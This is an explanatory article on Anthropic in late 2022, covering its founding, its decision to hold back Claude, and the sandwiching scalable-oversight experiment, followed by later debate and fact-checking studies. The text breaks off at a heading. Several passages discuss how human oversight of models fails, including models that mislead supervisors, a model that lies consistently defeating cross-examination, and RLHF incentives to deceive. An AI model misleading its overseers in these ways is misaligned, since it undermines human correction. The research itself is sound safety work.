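# Anthropic in November 2022: the sandwiching experiment and the FTX collapse

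## Where did Anthropic stand just before ChatGPT?

Anthropic, the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models, was less than two years old in November 2022 and had released no product. On 4 November its researchers posted *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al.), a paper on whether non-experts can get reliable answers from an unreliable model. On 11 November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Anthropic's largest early investor, filed for bankruptcy. On 30 November OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left, released ChatGPT.

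Anthropic had a chatbot of its own by then. It had finished training the system months before and had decided to keep it in-house.

### The founders and the company

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its vice president of research. His team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models ChatGPT descends from. In late 2020 he and six senior colleagues, including his sister Daniela, resigned. They founded Anthropic in January 2021, with Dario as chief executive and Daniela as president. Seven more OpenAI staff soon followed, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Billy Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME.

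Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the founders left OpenAI because they shared two beliefs. They thought AI models would keep improving, almost without end, as developers put more computing power into them. They also thought computing power alone would not give a model its values, so somebody had to work on safety as well. These beliefs alone don't quite explain why they resigned, since OpenAI had just let them train the largest language model of its day.

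One person who spoke with Amodei at the time told Perrigo that he distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Amodei would not comment on that. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 article that To Vima reprinted, described years of quarrels over power and credit, including a long fight to keep Brockman off the language-model project. When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In Hagey and Jin's fuller account, which draws on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, the founders had real worries about safety and had also fallen out with their bosses.

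Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which do good by selling useful products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of the technology. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company already had this structure by March 2022, when the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022) covered it. The structure lets directors give up profit for the sake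 of the purpose, but Perrigo thought it unclear whether members of the public could sue if the board neglected safety.

Perrigo reports that Anthropic had roughly 50 employees in the summer of 2022. Contrary Research, an investment research firm, puts the staff at 1,097 in 2025 and calls that a 471% increase since 2022, which would imply about 190 employees in 2022. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the company nearly quadrupled within months. Perrigo spent three days at the company and interviewed Amodei and nine senior employees, so 50 is the better figure for the summer. The number in November was probably somewhat higher.

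Several of Anthropic's first employees and funders had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative methods to work out how to do the most good, and whose members were among the first to take catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Early money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX. Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round in April 2022, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic*, a feature for India's Open Magazine.

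### Language models, chat assistants and RLHF

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a passage will continue. In training, the program is given a passage and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct prediction a little more likely. After many billions of such steps, the program can write fluent prose, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). In 2019, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out "scaling laws", formulas for how such models improve as developers enlarge them and train them on more data.

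A model fresh from this training is awkward to use. If you ask it "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with four more quiz questions, because quiz questions on the internet often come in lists. A chat assistant is the same kind of model, trained further to treat the user's words as a request and respond to them.

In 2022 the main method for this further training was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read pairs of answers from the model and mark which they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model to predict the score a person would give any answer. They then have the language model write many answers, score each one with the second model, and adjust the language model towards the answers that score well. Both companies relied on RLHF. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI listed "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs"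 among the chatbot's safety measures and credited the reductions to RLHF.

But RLHF trains a model towards what people prefer, and people can prefer a wrong answer if they can't tell it is wrong. This hardly matters for a question about the capital of Peru, but it matters a good deal if the model knows more than the person judging it. The problem of supervising such a model reliably is called scalable oversight, and it is the subject of the paper Anthropic posted on 4 November.

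### What Anthropic had published

Earlier that year, in April 2022, Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters and found that, in the larger models, RLHF did not damage performance on standard language tests and often improved it. Small models did worse on those tests after RLHF. They also found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, since an assistant can easily avoid harm by refusing to help.

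In July, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly, Askell and colleagues, showed that large models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the questions are in a suitable format, meaning that the models' confidence matches how often they are right. It also showed that such models can estimate with some success whether their own answers are true.

Ganguli, Lovitt, Kernion and colleagues followed in August with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The researchers paid members of the public to coax harmful output from models of several sizes and kinds, and collected almost 39,000 attacks. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, while plain language models showed no such trend.

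The company's other line of work was interpretability, the attempt to understand a model by examining its internal workings. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues) identified a small mechanism that continues patterns from earlier in a text, and gave evidence that it accounts for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In September, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues) showed that a small network can store more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. This helps explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

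Constitutional AI, the technique most closely associated with Claude, is missing from this list because Anthropic did not publish it until December 2022. The method has a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, so it needs much less human labelling of harmful output.

Anthropic also published selectively. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the company's strategy, explains that Anthropic generally does not publish work on making models more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. Anyone who read the April paper still knew that Anthropic could build a chat assistant, but outsiders could not know how good the current one was or whether the company meant to release it.

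### The decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, while Perrigo writes that the company finished it in the summer. The two dates may refer to different stages, since developers commonly adjust a model for months after its main training run. Perrigo writes that the staff were in awe of the model, which was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before. According to Singh, employees debated on the company's Slack whether to release it. Some feared that a successful release would push other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots, leaving little time for testing.

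Amodei decided to wait. He has explained why several times since, most recently on an Indian podcast in February 2026. In remarks that NDTV quoted, he said the company was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and wanted enough time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he also called the decision "very commercially expensive". Perrigo thinks waiting likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

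These accounts mix two reasons for the wait. If Anthropic was worried that Claude might be unsafe, it could release Claude once it had passed its tests, but if it was worried about starting a race, it had to wait until somebody else had started one. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. This fits the worry about a race much better than the worry about safety.

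A more sceptical reading is that Anthropic was not ready to launch. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. A New York Times column of February 2023, reprinted in the Khaleej Times, described frequent ChatGPT outages caused by a lack of processing power, and running costs that were likely millions of dollars a week. OpenAI had these problems even with around 375 employees and a rich partner in Microsoft. Anthropic had perhaps a seventh of the staff, and a product that popular could have overwhelmed it. Claude also may not have been finished in the summer of 2022, since Anthropic tested it with selected partners for months before formally introducing it.

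All of this evidence is circumstantial. It shows that a launch would have been hard, but Amodei may still have decided against one for the reasons he gives. However, the company's explanations all date from after ChatGPT's success, when Anthropic had an obvious interest in explaining why it had come second. The fear of a race was probably a real reason, and a shortage of people and computers would have made it much easier to act on. Amodei told Perrigo, "I suspect it was the right thing to do," adding that the choice was "not totally clear-cut".

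### Why OpenAI went first

Anthropic's unreleased model may still have helped to start the race. In a June 2026 story carried by the Daily Sabah, Reuters reported that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, and that Altman at once told staff to get a competing product out as fast as possible. OpenAI had been considering releasing a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside its next model, GPT-4. The story relies on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom recalled the sudden order to "ship this in two weeks".

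The New York Times column had told much the same story three years earlier, citing three unnamed people. It also said that the order came in mid-November with a two-week deadline, and that ChatGPT appeared thirteen days later, which would put the order at about 17 November. According to the column, some executives feared that "rival companies" might upstage them with chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, and thought that releasing an older model early would bring in useful feedback. The column mentioned Anthropic only in passing, as a company that was raising money, and did not say which rivals the executives had in mind.

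There is good evidence for both the haste and the fear of competitors, but only the Reuters story identifies Anthropic as the competitor. Its sources were recalling events from more than three years earlier, when the two companies were racing each other to the stock market and the origins of their rivalry made an appealing news story. The report is plausible, but it would be stronger if a document or a named witness supported it.

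If it is right, it weakens Amodei's reasoning, because holding Claude back could prevent a race only if rivals responded to products, and here a rumour was enough. Some of the critics whom Perrigo cites argue more broadly that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure by building frontier models at all, whatever it decides to release. Amodei could answer that a public launch in the summer would have set off the same scramble several months sooner. That seems likely, so the decision probably delayed it by a few months.

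ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within two months, according to the Times column. OpenAI had billed it as a "research release", and some of its employees had expected a chatbot built on a two-year-old model to seem boring. Once ChatGPT was out, keeping Claude private could do little to slow anyone down. Anthropic let a handful of companies test Claude, including the workspace company Notion, the question-and-answer site Quora and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Singh recounts that they had been testing it for months when Anthropic formally introduced it in March 2023. Only approved customers could use it then, and the general public got access with Claude 2 in July.

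## How did the sandwiching experiment work, and what did it find?

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) described a way to test scalable oversight methods on existing models and tried it on one of Anthropic's.

### The problem of scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had used the term "scalable oversight" for a narrower problem, which was mostly that people don't have time to check everything an AI does. Its example is a robot that cleans an office and should throw away sweet wrappers but put a stray phone aside, in case somebody comes back for it. The staff know what should happen to each object, but the robot can't ask them about every one, so it has to work out the right behaviour from a few answers.

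In the problem Bowman and colleagues study, the model may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task needs, so asking the supervisors more often won't help. The researchers also want methods that would keep working if a model were deliberately misleading people.

In 2022 nobody could test such methods directly, because no model was better than people at most things. Researchers could try them on existing models, but an expert could usually just check those models' work, so elaborate supervision seemed unnecessary.

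### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, suggested a way round this in a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers can take a model that beats some people at a task, even if it doesn't beat everybody, and ask the people it beats to supervise it.

Her main example was medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on more medical research than any one doctor could read, so it could plausibly give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was also trained on outdated research and those strangers' posts, so its answers were unreliable. The test was whether people with no medical training could get reliably good advice from it without consulting a doctor or a medical book. They might ask the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that stayed the same and came with sensible evidence. Doctors would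 then check how well they had done.

Cotra called this sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The same design would work if people who can't program supervised a model that writes code and software engineers served as the experts.

In Bowman and colleagues' version, the non-experts understand the task and try in good faith, but they lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it alone or judge the model's work. The model has most of what the task needs but doesn't use it reliably when simply asked. The experts can do the task well but stay out of the experiment until the end. The non-experts aren't even allowed to use material written by experts, since none will exist for problems beyond every human expert. Researchers still use these roles. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, a user with little software experience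 guides a model that is writing software requirements.

A full sandwiching project has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to get good work out of the model until they are convinced it is reliable. The experts then compare the result with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the method of supervision and run the inner loop again. They finally judge whether any method of that kind works and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. The aim is a method that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, because nobody could check the work of a model that outperforms every expert.

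Bowman and colleagues simplified this design in two ways, which they call relaxations. One was to keep the model fixed, so participants could chat with it but could not retrain it or look inside it. The experiment therefore tested a person and model working as a team, whereas Cotra had wanted people to improve the model itself. The researchers thought a success would be almost as informative, since developers could later train the model on the team's good answers.

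The other relaxation was to use answer keys in place of experts. The researchers chose multiple-choice tests that came with the correct answers, so they didn't have to hire specialists. But an answer key can only be used to check answers, not to find out how well the same model would do with an expert in charge, and the full design depends on that comparison.

Sandwiching can test any method of supervision, such as debate, in which a model argues both sides of a question and a person picks the winner. Bowman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown debate or similar methods to work in practice. Researchers have tested debate a good deal since then. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, uses it to help a weaker judge score a stronger model's answers. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield knew of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such methods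 in production when they wrote *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

For their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues picked the plainest method available. They let people chat with the model in whatever way they liked.

### The design

The experiment used two tests that are hard for ordinary people, for different reasons. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Many of its questions come from practice exams, and most people have never studied most of the subjects.

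QuALITY has questions about texts of about 5,000 words, many of them old science fiction stories. An educated reader can answer the questions after reading the text, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so Bowman and colleagues set a limit of five minutes. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) gave people only 45 seconds to skim each text, and for about half of the questions, most people chose a wrong answer.

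The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model trained for helpfulness but not for harmlessness, using the RLHF method from Anthropic's April paper.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each test. It paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. The researchers analysed the results of four people per test, leaving out one in each group who had done far better than the others when working without help.

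Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. Anything people learned from practice would therefore have raised their unassisted scores and made the assistant's benefit look smaller. Nobody could reuse an answer from the first round because the questions were different, although one set may have been a little easier than the other.

The screen showed a chat window and a question with four options. The assistant saw the question only if participants typed or pasted it into the chat. For QuALITY, the chat already contained the text. A reset button cleared the conversation from the assistant's memory, but participants could still scroll up and read it. Resetting was useful because the assistant tended to avoid contradicting itself, so after one mistake it often gave later answers that fit the mistake. Participants also rated their confidence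 in each answer on a five-step scale from 25%, equivalent to a guess, to 100%.

After each answer, the researchers showed participants the correct one so that they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. This departs from sandwiching, because in the situation the researchers care about, nobody has the correct answer. The feedback probably didn't inflate the scores much, since the questions were too varied for one answer to reveal much about the next, and accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

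### The results

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best-of-20 reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, voting | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the "model alone" scores, the researchers gave the assistant each question with its options and took the letter it rated most probable. For "best-of-20 reasoning", they told it to think step by step and generated 20 samples of reasoning per question. They kept the sample scored highest by the model that predicts human preferences in RLHF, and had the assistant use it to answer. On MMLU they also put five sample questions with correct answers at the start, which by itself raised the score from 57.2%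 to 61.9%.

People working with the assistant beat the model's best score by about ten percentage points on both tests. They beat their own unassisted scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The gain over the model matters more for scalable oversight, because someone who just copied the assistant's answers would have scored about as well as the model alone. The participants must have added something, whether by catching its mistakes or by knowing some answers themselves.

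QuALITY fits the sandwiching design better than MMLU. On QuALITY the model was clearly ahead of the unassisted people, as the design requires. On MMLU the plain model and the average person had the same score, and four people voting without help did as well as the model at its best.

The expert figures at the bottom of the table are rough. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated 89.8% for MMLU from the scores of exam candidates at the 95th percentile, and made an educated guess for exams where they had no such scores. The QuALITY figure comes from paid readers, not specialists. Pang and colleagues had three of them answer each question with no time limit, and the majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

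Hendrycks and colleagues had already reported that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, scored 34.5% on MMLU questions. Bowman and colleagues mistakenly thought they were the first to try the questions on people. The Surge participants scored 57.2% without help, so they were unusually able or careful non-experts.

### Counting the votes

The researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence. If a participant chose B with 60% confidence, the researchers gave B a probability of 60% and split the other 40% evenly among the three remaining options. They then multiplied the four participants' probabilities for each option and selected the option with the largest product. They treated "certain" as 99%, because at 100% one person could reduce every other option to zero. A participant who reported 25% confidence gave every option the same probability and so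 had no influence.

Suppose, with three voters for simplicity, that two people choose A at 42% and one chooses B at 99%. Each of the two A voters gives B a third of the remaining 58%, or about 19.3%. The B voter gives A a third of the remaining 1%, or about 0.33%. The products are:

- A: 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.0033 ≈ 0.0006
- B: 0.193 × 0.193 × 0.99 ≈ 0.037

B wins by a factor of about 60, even though two of the three people chose A. If both A voters were 80% sure, B would still win by about two to one. The rule is sensible if people are certain only when they have good reason to be, but it can do damage if the assistant has talked someone into a wrong answer.

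Without the assistant, voting added almost nine points on MMLU and hardly anything on QuALITY. People know different school subjects, so some can answer questions that others can't, but nobody had time to read the QuALITY stories. With the assistant, voting added nine points on QuALITY and under three on MMLU. Perhaps the MMLU participants, who had no text to check the assistant against, tended to accept the same mistakes.

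Each vote covers only 100 questions, so chance alone could move the result by seven to ten points in either direction. Chance could barely explain the 12-point gap between the assisted and unassisted votes on MMLU, and it could not explain the 36-point gap on QuALITY.

### How participants questioned the assistant

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. One noted that it could do calculus despite being "subpar with arithmetic". They found it useful to ask for definitions and specific facts before asking the whole question, so that a confident wrong answer couldn't sway them early on. They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and pressed reset between questions. If the assistant called two incompatible options true, they knew something was wrong. Correcting the assistant helped when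 the participant was right, but the assistant sometimes went along with a participant's misunderstanding.

The researchers picked a dialogue at random for the paper's appendix, and it gives a good idea of how this went. The question is about an ageing widower who sells part of his farm to a development company in 1960. The deed requires anyone who later divides the land to keep to lots of at least two acres, with single-family homes only. The task is to decide whether this condition is an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant.

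The participant first pasted in the story without the four options and asked what the condition was an example of. The assistant called it a "restrictive covenant", which was not one of the options. The participant then asked for other names for a restrictive covenant, but none of the names the assistant gave was an option either.

After a reset, the participant left the story out and asked what the terms meant. The assistant explained that a negative covenant is a promise not to do certain things, an affirmative covenant is a promise to do something, and a covenant for quiet enjoyment protects a tenant from interference by the landlord. It said a restriction on lot size and type of dwelling would be a negative covenant. It then defined an easement as a right to use someone else's land for a specific purpose, which doesn't fit the story.

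The participant reset the chat once more, pasted in the whole story with all four options, and again got "negative covenant", which was the correct answer.

The participant would probably have got the same answer by pasting in everything at the start, but the extra work gave them a reason to believe it. By the end, the participant, who had no legal training, could see that a ban on small lots is a promise not to do something, and the assistant had given the same answer in two conversations that it could not connect. This isn't proof, since a model can make the same mistake twice, but it is much better than taking the assistant's word for it.

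On QuALITY, participants had less time to reset the chat and did so about once every ten questions, compared with twice per question on MMLU. Their best tactic was to ask for a quotation from the story and then search the text to see whether it was there. Without a quotation, they could search for an unusual term that the assistant had mentioned, such as "radium gun". Once they had confirmed a fact, they built it into the next question, for example by asking why a character was not at the party instead of whether he was there. The assistant was more likely to make things up about matters of interpretation, such as a story's message.

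Quotations could also show that the assistant had little evidence for its answers. In a dialogue about "The Soul Eaters", a story about a space patrol captain, a participant asked for the passage that explained the downside of the captain's night in a pleasure palace. The assistant answered that he had let a space pirate escape, but it quoted a passage about him rereading a letter from a woman. When the participant asked whether anybody mugs the captain, it said yes and described a space battle. The participant kept checking details from the four options one at a time and chose the correct option.

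The instructions had suggested some of these tactics, namely asking for quotations, asking very precise questions and resetting the chat several times. It is also hard to tell how much the tactics helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on MMLU, longer conversations and resets went with more wrong answers, though this may be because people spent longer on the questions they found hardest.

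## How much does the result show about supervising stronger models?

Bowman and colleagues did not think their result justified relying on chat to supervise more capable models, for several reasons. The questions had clear right answers, and nobody tried to retrain the model. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they never had to judge when a method had become reliable enough to use. They had only the assistant's answers to their questions, which may have left out relevant information in the model. Multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had been trained on something like the task, whereas oversight will matter most on tasks unlike anything in a model's training. The researchers had also dropped two of their ten participants, and people using the assistant were sometimes very confident in wrong answers.

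### Dropped participants and small samples

The person dropped from the MMLU group scored 84% without help, and the person dropped from the QuALITY group scored 89%. The researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating, but they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Both beat the model's best score, so neither was the kind of non-expert that sandwiching requires.

The paper gives no averages that include them, but including them would raise the unaided average from 57.2% to about 63% on MMLU and from 48.6% to about 57% on QuALITY. Both would still be below the model's best scores of 65.6% and 66.9%, though the margin on MMLU would shrink to about three points.

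The average gain from using the assistant might shrink too. If the two had gained nothing, it would be about 15 points on MMLU instead of 18, and 23 on QuALITY instead of 28. They might even have done worse with the assistant, since someone who gets 84% alone could lose many points by following a model that is right about 60% of the time.

Sample size matters more, at least for MMLU. The standard error measures how much chance would typically move the difference between two group votes of 100 questions each. For scores p and q it is √(p(1−p)/100 + q(1−q)/100), or 6.3 points for 78% and 66%. The 12-point gain on MMLU is about 1.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about 6% of the time. The 36-point gain on QuALITY is about six standard errors. The paper reports no such test, so these figures are calculated from its published scores.

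The participants' ten-point lead over the model is a little more secure than the MMLU vote. Even if all four people always got the same questions right, making their 400 answers worth no more than 100 independent ones, the lead would still be about 2.3 standard errors on each test. Every participant also scored above 71% with the assistant, higher than the model ever scored alone.

### Confident mistakes

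With the assistant, people's average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The extra confidence was justified on QuALITY, where the calibration error (the average gap between how confident people were in their answers and how often they were right) fell from 17 points to 7. On MMLU, the calibration error doubled from 6 points to 12.

The group votes were more overconfident. On MMLU, 84 of the 100 group answers had the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right. On QuALITY, 89 answers had the maximum confidence and 88% of those were right. That means about 16 of the group's 22 wrong answers on MMLU, and about 11 of the 14 on QuALITY, had maximum confidence. A supervisor who rechecked only the answers below 99% confidence would have missed most of the mistakes.

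The voting rule probably explains part of this. If four people are each 80% sure of the same option, multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the products to add up to 100% makes the group more than 99.9% sure. That would be reasonable if the four had judged independently, but the participants had all consulted the same assistant.

The paper's appendix shows how the assistant could mislead someone. An MMLU question asks which style of leadership got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White, and the correct answer is authoritarian. The participant asked about the experiment, reset the chat, and asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work. The assistant said no, the democratic group had been the most productive and the laissez-faire group the least. After another reset, the participant asked the same about authoritarian leadership.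 The assistant said that this was also false and that authoritarian leadership had been the least effective, and the participant chose "democratic".

This participant used the tactics that had worked for others. The assistant gave two different answers about which style came last, which was a warning sign. But it rejected the correct option both times, and someone who has never heard of the experiment can't tell that the assistant is wrong. Cross-examination works on a model that changes its answers, but as Recchia and colleagues point out, it would probably fail against one that holds a consistent false belief or lies competently.

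### What the participants added

Recchia and colleagues suspect that the MMLU participants may have done little checking. They could have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. This would fit the transcripts, in which people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication dataset from the same researchers, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8.

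Such a strategy could raise accuracy considerably. If a person and a model are each right 57% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.43 × 0.43, or about 82%, of the questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would score 82%, compared with the participants' 75%, without finding any flaws in the model's reasoning. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person could add at most three points to the model's score.

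The QuALITY results are better evidence that participants checked the assistant's answers. They didn't know the stories beforehand, but they could look up the assistant's quotations in the text. Recchia and colleagues found no link on QuALITY between conversation length and whether the answer was right.

They also ran two experiments on questions that people were unlikely to know anything about. In one, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could chat with GPT-3.5, and the instructions included the tactics from the Anthropic study. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People scored 55% before the chat and 71% after it, but would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. They got 72 questions right where the model's own answer was wrong,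 but the scores imply that they got roughly 100 wrong where it was right.

The other experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The answers were again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if they also had GPT-4's list of things to look up. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and the best two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, apparently because they counted anything that supported part of the answer as support for the whole. This confirmation bias is a serious problem for any method in which the supervisor already knows the model's answer.

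These results fit the wider pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. It pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than either member alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect either way. The Anthropic result on QuALITY is an exception, because the model did better than the people and the team still did better than the model.

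### Debate experiments, 2022 to 2024

Other researchers tested debate on human judges. The early studies all used two-option questions from QuALITY but reached opposite results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people one written argument for each answer, which didn't help. They added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and that didn't help either.

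In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) then had skilled human debaters, most from a university debate team, argue in front of judges who could not read the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did much the same with language models as debaters. Both studies compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

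| | What judges could read | No arguments | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The story, for five minutes | 74.8 | – | 72.2 |
| Michael and colleagues | Arguments and short quotations | – | 74 | 84 |
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and short quotations | 60 | 78 | 88 |

The results disagree mostly because the judges had different access to the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look things up in it, and they saw the relevant quotations whether or not they saw the arguments, so the debaters had little to add. The other judges knew almost nothing about the story except what the debaters showed them. Their software also marked which quotations were genuine, so a dishonest debater could quote selectively but couldn't pass off an invented quotation as real.

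The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it should, because an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half of the time is much less useful than Anthropic's assistant, which was meant to help and was right more often than not. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than the single adviser. They suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for a difference to show.

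Khan and colleagues found some support for this. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judgments, but more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. Having an opponent who can point out flaws seems to matter more as arguments become more persuasive.

Training could also make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people check a small model's answers before and after RLHF. The model barely improved at the tasks, but people made more mistakes when checking its answers. On QuALITY, with three minutes per question, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% under one training signal and from 40.8% to 48.2% under another. On programming tasks, with ten minutes, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

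Those numbers now look doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but the original study is poor evidence of how strong the effect is in practice.

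### People judging newer models

Two large studies since then have used much stronger AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked people to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, it scored 60.5%, while a majority vote of people scored 71.3%. Leaving only those 280 to people raised the overall score to 89.3%.

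The researchers then gave people several kinds of AI help with the difficult sentences. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. Showing them only the search results and quotations it had found worked better and brought the overall score to 91.3%. Similarly, the QuALITY participants' best tactic was to ask the assistant for a quotation and check it. But as people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them do worse.

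A person can also gain from AI help without supervising the AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), law students reviewed debt cases in which the court might rule against a defendant who had not responded. Students with an AI assistant did better mostly because they agreed with correct recommendations on cases that unaided students got wrong. That is useful to a court, but it is weak evidence of whether the students would have caught a bad recommendation.

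In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied debate again, with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. They chose little-known topics in science and technology, and balanced the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about their topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had also studied judges with strong prior beliefs, but about COVID-19.

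Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The debate result is the best recent evidence that debate can change people's minds in the right direction, and unlike the experiments with hidden stories, it didn't depend on keeping a text from the judges. But there were only two options, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A confidence-weighted vote among several people gave the best result, 65.3%, and letting them discuss the debate first didn't improve accuracy.

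Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who hope to save money by replacing human judges with weaker models can't assume that results from people will apply to those models.

### When the model outgrows the experts

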